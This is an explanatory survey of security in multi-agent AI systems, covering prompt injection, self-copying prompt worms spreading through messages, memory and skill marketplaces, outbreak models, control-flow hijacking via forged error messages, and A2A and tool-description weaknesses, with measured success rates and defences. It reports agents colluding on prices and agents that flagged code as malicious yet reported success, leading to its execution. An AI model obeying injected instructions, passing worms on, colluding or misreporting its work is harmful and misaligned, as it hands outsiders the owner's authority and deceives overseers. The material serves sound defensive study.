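# Security Risks of Multi-Agent AI Systems: Vulnerabilities, Machine-Speed Attacks and Threat Taxonomies

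## What is a multi-agent AI system, and why is its security a separate question?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that pass messages, share memory and delegate work to one another. Multi-agent security is the study of attacks and failures that arise or worsen because the agents interact. The name goes back to a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats the subject as a separate field from ordinary computer security and the security of single AI models, because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

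### Agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, uses a tool, and observes the result, which becomes part of the text it works from in the next round. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and returns the results as text. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves an action. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it has no loop.

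A multi-agent system contains two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs can affect one another. "Separately addressable" means that a message or task can go to a specific agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, defines these systems by how their agents interact, regardless of how many models they use. A thousand copies of one model count as a thousand agents if each copy runs as a separate participant and can affect the others. A program that asks a model the same question ten times and keeps the best answer is a single participant.

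Suppose the owner of an online shop asks three agents to replace an outdated software library, which is ready-made code that the shop's website depends on. The planner, or orchestrator, splits the request into parts and assigns them to the other two agents, its sub-agents. The research agent reads web pages and manuals and writes notes on how to carry out the upgrade, but it cannot change the website. The planner turns these notes into a list of steps for the coding agent, which does the upgrade. The coding agent has shell access, which means it can give commands directly to the computer's operating system. It can install programs, delete files and read any stored password that its account can reach. The owner sees the finished website but may not see any of the text the agents passed to each other.

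Agents in a multi-agent system pass messages, shared state, permissions and group decisions to one another, and each of these has its own security requirement. For example, a planner agent can properly weigh a research agent's answer only if the message still shows who wrote it and where the content came from. Summarizing the message can easily remove that information.

Shared state is memory, files, plans or summaries that several agents can read or write, such as the research agent's notes. The notes outlast the exchange that produced them, so a false or planted sentence in them can affect an agent that starts work days later, even after the source web page is gone.

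In delegation, one agent hands another a task and some of the permissions needed to do it. The planner might give the coding agent the right to edit the website's code and run commands on a test machine. For delegation, the condition is that the coding agent's actions stay within the purpose and scope the owner intended, even though the owner never wrote to the coding agent.

A group decision combines several agents' outputs into one result, such as a vote, an agreed answer or a judgment that the job is finished. The three agents might vote on whether the new website is ready for customers. Three votes are worth more than one only if the voters judge independently, and copies of the same model often do not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents built on one model started a software project at the same moment, and 18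 of them gave a new branch of the code the same name.

Much of this traffic runs over shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to external tools and data. The research agent could use it to search the shop's document store. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers find and message one another. The planner could use it to ask another company's agent to translate the new web pages.

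### How an attack gets in

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by getting an agent to follow instructions in text that it reads as data. The injection is indirect when it arrives through a web page, file, email or tool result, so the attacker never communicates with the agent or its user.

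Suppose an attacker edits a public page about the outdated library and adds a line that lists an extra package, written by the attacker, as a requirement for the upgrade. The research agent copies the line into its notes, and the planner makes it step four of the plan. The coding agent installs the package, and the attacker's program now runs on the shop's machine, even though the attacker had no shell access. In computer security terms, the coding agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

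An inspector who looked at each agent separately might find nothing wrong. The research agent summarised a page on the right topic, the planner wrote a plausible plan, and the coding agent carried out an assignment from its legitimate orchestrator. The fault is visible only to someone who traces the steps from the web page to the command. Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so an organisation has to govern the system as a whole. They add a difficulty that human organisations do not have. When a company starts many agents from a single specification, they all share any flaw in it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that even an observer who can read every message may miss covert coordination between agents, because they can hide it in messages that look harmless.

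Whether a system counts as secure depends on the attacker its owner has in mind. A threat model is a description of that attacker and of what needs protection. According to Yang and colleagues, it must include the attacker's position, what the attacker can control, how long that influence lasts, and whom and what the system has to protect. For the shop, one requirement might be that an outsider who can only edit public web pages must not be able to run commands on the shop's machines. If the attacker is instead an employee who can write in the shared notes, a filter on incoming web pages is useless. A threat taxonomy is a broader, organised list of the ways attackers can break a kind of system or the system can fail. Security teams use such lists to check that their threat models have left nothing out.

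### How many agents now work together

The largest published cases come from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at the same time. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on that problem took 2.7 million messages, which a person reading one per second without sleeping would need a month to get through.

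Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents were organized like those in the online shop, but on a much larger scale. One lead agent had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and 999 helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database, and they submitted proofs to a shared code repository. The whole effort depended on this shared state, and Anthropic's engineers treated it as something to monitor.

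Cost is one reason to divide work this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for a strong model that plans and hands execution to cheaper worker agents. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the combination reached 96 percent of the strong model's performance at 46 percent of its cost.

Ordinary businesses were well behind the laboratories in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding tools, which already started worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Customer-service systems might pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time. Agents belonging to different employees did interact by accident, through documents, calendars and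 code that they all edited. Newer products make such interaction part of the design. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists a tool that lets several people's agents fill one food order, and Slack channels in which a whole team works alongside agents from several makers. The record-setting runs are thus a poor guide to the typical deployment, but agents can now interact without anyone setting out to build a multi-agent system.

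### When does interaction make the difference?

An attack that succeeds against a multi-agent system may owe nothing to the presence of several agents. It might have worked just as well on one. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security result:

- An inherited effect stays largely the same without the interaction. A planted sentence makes the research agent give a false answer, as it would if it worked alone.
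- An amplified effect can happen to a lone agent, but interaction makes it likelier, wider, longer-lasting or more harmful. The false answer goes into the shared notes, and the planner and the coding agent rely on it as well.
- A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps come together. The hacking group GTG-1002 divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate sub-agents, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026).
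- A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that exists only in the relations among agents. Collusion over prices takes at least two sellers.

An experimenter can tell inherited, amplified and composition-induced effects apart by running the system with and without interaction between the agents, while keeping the attack, model, task and definition of harm the same. Both versions need many runs because a language model can behave differently each time. Suppose the attack on the shop succeeds in 40 out of 100 runs when the agents are connected. If it still succeeds in about 40 when they are disconnected, the effect is inherited. If it succeeds in only 10, interaction amplified the effect, and if it never succeeds, this suggests that the combination created the effect. The experimenter also has to record how far the harm spread, how long it lasted and what permissions it reached,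 because an attack may succeed equally often in both versions but reach one agent in one version and three in the other.

Arif, Lou and Zheng used a comparison of this kind in a 2026 study of conjunctive prompt attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful instruction into fragments. They tested the fragments both individually and combined. Yang and colleagues cite the study as direct evidence of a compositional effect, but most of the published evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited have no comparison suited to the effect in question.

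The result also depends on what the experimenter removes. If the experimenter stops the online shop's research agent from passing its notes to the planner, the attacker's package is never installed, and the effect looks composition-induced. If a single agent with both web access and a shell does the whole job instead, it might install the package just as readily, and the effect would then look inherited. Both findings would be correct, because the first experiment tests whether the attack needs this particular hand-off, while the second tests whether one agent with the same powers would be any safer. Yang and colleagues warn that changing a system's design often alters communication, shared state, permissions and oversight at once. They advise experimenters to vary one of these at a time where possible and to report the other changes where it is not.

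Structurally multi-agent effects can't be studied by removing the other agents. A single seller cannot collude, so the absence of collusion in a market of one is uninformative. The comparison has to keep the group and change something within it. Anthropic did this with three to eight agents that sold identical goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication but kept the sellers in the market, the agents could no longer agree openly but still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

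A change caused by interaction between agents is a security failure only if it violates a property that someone has undertaken to protect. Paliskara and colleagues compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. The separate agents produced worse group outcomes in all four test environments, which is good evidence that interaction affects performance. The result would also be evidence about security if, for instance, one user's agent had spent money that the rules reserved for another user.

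Interaction can also lower risk. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may be more or less secure depending on the models, the protocols, the roles and the property at stake. If the shop's work is split among three agents instead of given to one agent with every permission, the agent that reads untrusted web pages cannot itself run a command, and the owner can add checks where one agent hands work to another. Having several sources of information can also protect an agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The overlap made the lies detectable, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85 percent, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

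## How does a malicious instruction spread from one agent to the next?

A malicious instruction spreads when an agent reads it and leaves a copy where another agent will read and obey it. The copy may be sent in a message or stored in shared state, such as a memory or a file, until an agent opens it. An instruction that tells its reader to copy it is a self-replicating prompt. Researchers call an attack that uses such a prompt a worm, after the programs that spread between computers without user action.

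In the online shop, the attacker's line about an extra package reached the coding agent because the research agent and the planner treated it as useful information. If the planner had written a shorter summary of the notes, it might have left the line out. A self-replicating prompt is more likely to be passed on because it instructs each agent to reproduce the whole passage. The research agent would copy the passage into its notes, and the planner would copy it into the list of steps. The coding agent might then write it into a comment in the website's code, where agents working on the site a month later would read it.

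### Spread through messages

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested an attack that copies itself from one agent to the next, using chains of agents that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attack. The later agents, which included a summariser, an editor and a writer, worked only from what other agents had written. The attack told each agent to abandon its task, do a job suited to its tools and pass the attack text on. Stealing data took at least three agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the private records and one to write the code that sent them out.

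For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler attack that reached the second agent but did not tell it to keep copying the text. When all the agents could read the full message history, self-replication raised the success rate of scams, malware links and false content by 13.92 percent with GPT-4o and by 209 percent with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20 percent less often, because a single agent that failed to copy the text broke the chain. In that setting, the simpler attack rarely got past the second agent. But in data theft through longer chains with a shared history, the simpler attack did better by 8.48 percent on average, probably because copying the text made a complicated task harder.

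A spreading instruction can do damage without stealing anything. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes CORBA, a 2025 attack in which a malicious pattern passes from agent to agent and suppresses useful coordination across the network. Because the attack does its harm by disrupting coordination, the attacker does not need to reach an agent that holds passwords or can run commands.

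One defence against spread through messages is a provenance label, which records where a piece of text came from. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the next agent could distinguish another agent's output from the user's request. The label alone cut the attack success rate by only 5 percent, since the model may still follow instructions in labelled text. Another defence, marking agents' text with a special symbol, stopped every attack at first, but 76 percent succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack to it. The two defences together stopped all the attacks in the test. However, the researchers wrote those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences. They did not measure whether the labels made the agents worse at their ordinary work.

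### Persistence in shared state

Yang and colleagues distinguish spread through shared state from spread through messages because stored text can reinfect an agent. If the shop's owner restarts the research agent, the agent picks up the planted line again as soon as it reads its notes.

The best-known demonstration is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi present in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and named after the internet worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Before writing, such an assistant searches a store of past emails for ones related to the task and adds them to the model's input. The attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant stores. When the user later writes about a related subject, the search retrieves the hostile email, and the model copies the attack text into the new draft, along with private details from other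 stored emails. The new recipient's assistant stores that email and becomes the next carrier. Nobody has to click a link or open an attachment, but, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the application must store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the emails of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 for each employee. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails for each draft, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts leaked private data and carried a full copy of the attack. The attack's success depended heavily on whether the search found the hostile email. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the store, it found an email that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for one that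 opened with general greetings. Once the email was retrieved, more than 90 percent of copies were still complete and leaking data at the eleventh hand-over, and between 40 and 80 percent at the twentieth.

To spread, an instruction in memory also has to be recalled ahead of the agent's other memories. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and kept separate memories. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance, and it gave the attack text 1.94 out of 10. The infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added wording aimed at the rating model, the score rose to 10 and the infection reached all the agents in a town of 20 within 6.3 turns on average.

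Malicious instructions can also spread between agents through other kinds of storage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which an attack persisted and spread among AI coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers store and share code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that MINJA, a 2025 attack, planted entries in an agent's memory with 98.2 percent success using only queries to the agent. That figure measures only the planting of entries, which do further harm only if a later session or another agent reads them. An agent that gives new sub-agents a copy of its memory would also copy any planted entries.

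Cohen and colleagues proposed a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that compares a model's input with its output, since a self-replicating prompt appears in both. In their tests it caught every worm and raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless outputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports much weaker results for DonkeyRail, a later public version. Xiao planted an instruction to do a harmless sum in relays of three email agents, and counted an attack as working only if the second and third agents both did the sum with new numbers. The filter missed 8 of the 19 working attacks, because an instruction can survive complete rewording. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from the same model, because quotations and templates reproduce their source too.

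When Xiao tried a stricter alarm threshold, the filter caught only 1 of the 19 attacks and still flagged 15 legitimate replies. At the original threshold, blocking every flagged reply would have cut the legitimate tasks completed by a second model, gpt-6.1-sol, from 188 to 93. Half of the test tasks required heavy copying, so the loss in everyday email would probably be smaller.

### How fast can an outbreak grow?

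Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied the mathematics of epidemics to agents. In each round of their model, all the agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers, and the infection can pass only from the asker to the answerer. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the infection, β the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers during the round. The share in the next round is then:

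*c*(next) = (1 − γ)*c* + ½β*c*(1 − *c*)

The first term counts the carriers that have not recovered, and the second counts new infections. A pair can produce a new infection only if the asker is a carrier and the answerer is not, which happens with probability *c*(1 − *c*). The factor of one half appears because there is one pair for every two agents.

To find how long an outbreak takes, Gu and colleagues turn this rule into a smooth curve. Starting from one carrier among *N* agents, the number of rounds needed to reach a share *c* is:

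*T* = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln *N* + ln(*c*(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − β*c*))]

If infection is certain (β = 1), no agent recovers (γ = 0) and the target is half of a population of one million agents, the second logarithm is zero and *T* = 2 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 27.6, or 28 rounds. A population a thousand times larger would take only about 14 more rounds. However, the smooth curve somewhat overestimates the speed of spread. The number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round under the round-by-round rule, compared with about 1.65 under the curve, so the infection passes the halfway mark in round 34.

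Let β be the chance that an infected agent starting a chat with a healthy one infects it, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in each round. An outbreak dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 80 percent and γ is 10 percent, three quarters of the agents end up infected. Either raising γ to 40 percent or cutting β to 20 percent would end the outbreak.

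In the simulations, the agents ran mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. The researchers altered an image so that agents would keep retrieving it from their albums and produce a harmful output. In the largest run, almost all of the million agents had produced the output before round 32. To save computation, that run started with 1,024 agents already carrying the image, so it does not directly test growth from a single agent. The study also tried attacks in ordinary written instructions, which infected no agents.

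Agents in these simulations recovered when the malicious image was dropped from their album, which discarded its oldest image when full. When albums held ten images, between 78 and 90 percent of the agents were giving the harmful output in round 16, compared with between 44 and 56 percent when albums held two. A short memory therefore slows an outbreak but also loses legitimate images just as quickly. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition for an outbreak to die out.

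Random pairing also lets every agent meet every other agent, whereas most working systems have fixed connections. Jing and colleagues cite NetSafe, a 2024 study, among the evidence that a network's structure affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. In a chain, an agent that refuses to copy the instruction protects all the agents after it. An orchestrator that writes to every sub-agent can infect all of them in one step, so it is a good place for a filter.

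### OpenClaw and its skills marketplace

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services. It had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Owners can extend it with skills, add-on packages from a marketplace called ClawHub. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could publish a skill there after an automated malware scan, with no mandatory code review.

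If a malicious skill on such a marketplace steals passwords from everyone who installs it, it works like any other malicious download, and each victim gets it from the same source. It starts to spread like a worm when an infected agent persuades another agent to install it. A third case is a worm that uses AI to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that ran on its own language model inside a contained virtual network and devised a new attack for each machine. It exploited weaknesses in the machines themselves, so it could infect computers that were not running agents.

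Zhang and colleagues showed that a worm can spread between agents running unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. The worm exploits a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session and treats as authoritative. An infected agent gets a second agent to add the worm's instructions to its own file. The second agent then carries out the attack whenever it restarts and passes it to the agents it meets in shared chats. The researchers tested three routes: a link to a web page, a recommended skill and a direct message. They counted a trial as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, ran after a restart and were sent to other agents. The table shows the success rates over 2,250 trials.

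| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Allowing the worm up to three attempts per trial raised its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 to 78 percent. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none removed the attack from its file over five restarts.

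In chains of up to five hand-overs, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 by the skill route and 3.0 by the direct-message route. A skill stays identical however often agents recommend it, but agents gradually weaken an instruction when they retype it, for example by turning a coordinator's order into a colleague's suggestion. Xiao notes that *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) introduced a way for attackers to counter this by making instructions that survive summarising and paraphrasing.

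Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak across 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If owners cleaned 5 percent of the infected agents in each cycle, about 95 percent of agents would end up infected, even if all of them ran on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, between 37 and 58 percent of agents would stay infected, depending on the model. With the average success rate and only one contact per cycle, cleaning half would end the outbreak. These figures are best read as a worst case, because the projection assumes that every contact is a full attack of up to three attempts and that every agent has the default settings. Real chats also contain other messages, and people who might notice a strange request.

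The same study measured several defences. Written warnings in the agents' instructions cut the success rate from 65 percent to 37 percent at best, across four of the models. Blocking shell commands prevented the damage, but 70 percent of agents still passed the attack on. Only the sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes to the instruction file disappeared at the end of each session. The owner therefore also loses any useful changes the agent makes to that file.

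None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could analyse had the sandbox turned on. Some owners may neglect security settings because they are inconvenient. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands by hand, and went back to an older version of the software.

A different design can make it harder for the worm to spread. Hermes Agent, a separate framework, scans skills before installing them and loads their full text only when needed. Its scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers rewrote the attacks, the worm succeeded in 57 percent of trials, compared with 91 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

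### Do newer models resist better?

Models of the same period differ greatly in how often they pass on a malicious instruction. In the Morris II tests of chains with 20 hand-overs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying the attack in nearly all cases, while the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 percent. In Xiao's relays of November 2026, a working instruction spread in 19 of 72 chains with gpt-6-luna and in none of 72 with gpt-6.1-sol. The sol model was allowed some reasoning before it answered and luna was not, which may explain part of the difference. All 72 chains also used variants of one simple instruction, so they were not independent tests. Even if they had been, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 percent.

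More capable models are not always safer. Lee and Tiwari found that attacks on GPT-3.5 often failed because the model garbled the text or did the task wrong. GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks, but when it did obey one, it copied and carried out the instructions more accurately. The five models in the OpenClaw tests, all in use in early 2026, ranged from 40 to 84 percent. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the tests cannot show whether those companies' models would have resisted better.

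### Why is recovery less studied than spread?

Owners can respond to an infection by quarantine, which cuts infected agents off from the others, or by rollback, which restores their memory to an earlier state. Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of the key challenges in their analysis of defences. Recovery is neglected partly because of how experiments are usually designed. Zhang and colleagues wiped their test system before every trial, which is good practice for measuring infection but removes the state that a recovery test would have to repair. They assume a cleaning percentage in their projection, and in Agent Smith, recovery is a side effect of an agent's album filling up.

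Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare defences, do not fill the gap. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies with public materials and found that most of the evidence came from single agents, with less coverage of persistent threats and complex multi-agent systems.

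Recovery is also technically harder than detection. Jing and colleagues write that shared memory and network connections make rollback much more difficult than in a single-agent system. Suppose the research agent stored the hostile line on Monday, the planner used it on Tuesday and the coding agent changed the website on Wednesday. Restoring only the research agent's notes from Sunday would leave the compromised plan and website in place. Restoring everything to Sunday would remove the attack but also erase three days of legitimate work. To undo only the damage, the owner needs a record of which texts and actions came from the planted line, and summaries tend to lose that information. The owner also has to clean all the carriers before reconnecting them, because a restored agent can pick up the instruction again from any infected agent that writes to it.

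## How can an attacker borrow an agent's authority through delegation?

An attacker with no access to a system can still run commands in it by getting a request to an agent that has the necessary permission. Other agents can pass the request along through delegation, so the agent that acts on it receives it from another legitimate agent. The request does not need to copy itself as a worm does, because it has to reach only that one agent. Yang and colleagues call the outcome a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions, stored state or permissions pass from agent to agent and produce an effect outside their original purpose or scope.

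### Why every handoff looks valid

Suppose the online shop's research agent opens a web page about the outdated library. The attacker has replaced the upgrade guide with a fake error message that says the guide will open only after the reader downloads and runs a small program. The research agent cannot run programs, so it reports the problem to the planner. The planner needs the guide, so it assigns the job to the coding agent, which has shell access. The coding agent runs the program, which lets the attacker do whatever the coding agent can do on the shop's machine.

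A check at each handoff would find nothing wrong:

| Handoff | What a local check confirms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to research agent | The agent may read public pages | The error message is false |
| Research agent to planner | The report is genuine and concerns the upgrade | The request in it comes from an outsider |
| Planner to coding agent | The planner may assign work, and the coding agent may run programs | The owner never agreed to run a stranger's program |

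As with the planted package, the violation is visible only when someone traces the whole chain and compares the request's origin, purpose and permission with what the owner wanted. The request came from a stranger. The owner had asked for a library upgrade and granted shell access only for that job.

### Control-flow hijacking

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator decides the order in which agents act, known as the control flow. It bases this partly on status reports and error messages, which indicate whether a step has worked. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attacker can forge these reports to steer the system towards an agent that can do harm. They named the attack control-flow hijacking.

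The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. A user asked the system to show the contents of a file or web page, and the attack tried to make the system run a short program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. They altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. They ran each variant ten times.

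In the main test, a web page led the system to download a second file and run it. For comparison, the researchers asked the systems directly to run malicious code. The table gives the average result for the direct requests and the range of hijacking results across the frameworks and their orchestrators.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Ran the code on direct request | Ran the code when hijacked |
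|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45 to 64 percent for the five set-ups, although the unweighted means of their per-model figures range from 48.5 to 76.5 percent. Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Success also depended on how the attack was delivered. When the false error message and the program were on a single web page, the attack succeeded in only about a fifth of AutoGen runs. With a file already on the user's computer, it succeeded in 97 percent of GPT-4o runs under one AutoGen orchestrator, but in only 8 percent in MetaGPT.

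Some systems completed the attack after one of their agents had refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the agent that reads files wrote it instead, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

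These results show that a model's refusals do not reliably protect the system built on it. They are weaker evidence that having several agents caused the failure, because the researchers put the direct request to the whole system and did not test a single agent with the same tools. A single agent might have fallen for the same error message.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested trust between agents more directly. One agent sent another a malicious command, with no false error message or other disguise. Every model tested ran the command and still completed the original task correctly, so the answer would have given a user no reason to suspect an attack.

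Delegation can also hinder an attacker. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many attacks designed for single agents work far less well when a coordinator stands between the user and the sub-agents. The coordinator may choose a different sub-agent or drop the harmful part of the request when rewriting it. This protection is unreliable, because Jia and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that survived the rewriting. A forged error message is more likely to get through because it gives the coordinator a reason to pass the request on.

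CFH-Hard is a later, harder set of control-flow hijacking tests. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, its main attack path runs from outside content through trusted agents to an agent that can write code or send email. The system permits the input, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the final action is valid for the agent that requested it. If the orchestrator revises its plan, it may store the attacker's request in the new plan, where later agents treat it as part of the task.

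### False claims of identity and rank

An attacker who controls one agent inside a system can have it lie about its role. In *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), a malicious sub-agent tells the supervisor that it manages the user's daily tasks and should see each request before any specialist does. It also tells the other sub-agents to recommend involving it whenever the supervisor contacts them. The supervisor then receives the same recommendation from honest agents, which looks like independent confirmation even though it all originates with the malicious sub-agent. This is an example of inter-agent trust escalation, a failure mode listed in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

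### What MCP and A2A carry

An agent can check such a claim only if the message carries proof of who is asking and on whose behalf. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that MCP includes rules for using OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them in another without sharing a password. In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card digitally, but the protocol does not require it.

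In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned version 1.0 of the A2A specification into a formal model and searched it for attacks by participants that obey every rule. They found 11 weaknesses, even when they assumed that everyone had switched on every optional safeguard.

One of the most serious weaknesses is that each agent in a chain can verify only the agent that contacted it directly. Suppose the shop's planner asks another company's agent to translate the new web pages. That agent passes the job to a third, which asks for a login to the shop's document store. The request passes back along the chain and reaches the owner as if the planner had made it. Nothing in the protocol shows the owner which agent requested the login, and a dishonest agent in the middle could keep the login and reuse it.

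Another weakness is that A2A doesn't tie the identifier of a continuing conversation to an owner, so any logged-in client that learns the identifier can add a task to someone else's conversation and receive answers based on what that person said earlier. Lotfi and colleagues built machine-checked models of both weaknesses, and in each case adding the missing protection removed the attack. They reported both to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes. They analysed the specification, so individual products may already have their own protections.

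A signature on an agent card proves who published it, but the publisher can still lie about what the agent does. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. A card for a cryptocurrency agent, for instance, included an instruction to make that agent the reader's top recommendation. The small total suggests that few organisations offered A2A agents on the open internet, although the search would have missed agents on private networks.

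An orchestrator could have a separate model screen each card first, but this also shuts out legitimate agents. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 27 but wrongly flagged 73 benign ones.

### How A2A systems perform under attack

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested six attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official sample code, which they adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. Five of the attacks succeeded every time:

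- An agent with hidden abilities joined the system under a harmless-looking card.
- A user got a remote agent to fetch an internal address that only the agent could reach.
- An agent returned a document containing a script that could run in the user's browser.
- A flood of half-finished tasks used up the system's capacity.
- Agents sent a task round in circles until time ran out.

In the second attack on this list, the user borrows the remote agent's authority. The user lacks access to the internal address, but the orchestrator forwards the request and the remote agent opens the address with its own privileges.

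In the sixth attack, the system had to pick the one genuine agent card from among ten imitations, and it failed about 82 percent of the time. A random choice would fail 91 percent of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance.

The attacks succeeded every time against sample code, so a developer who starts from the samples and adds no protection is exposed to them. This result is weak evidence of how often attackers would defeat a hardened product. Li and colleagues then placed NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, between the user and the system. The filter cut the internal-address attack's success rate to between 23 and 48 percent, probably because such addresses are easy to recognise, but the script attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

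### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also borrow an agent's authority through its tools. Software connected through MCP gives the model a description of each tool in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. An attacker can poison a description by adding instructions to it. For example, the description of the shop's document-search tool might include an instruction to put stored passwords in every search. The agent may obey because the instruction comes with a tool that the owner chose to install.

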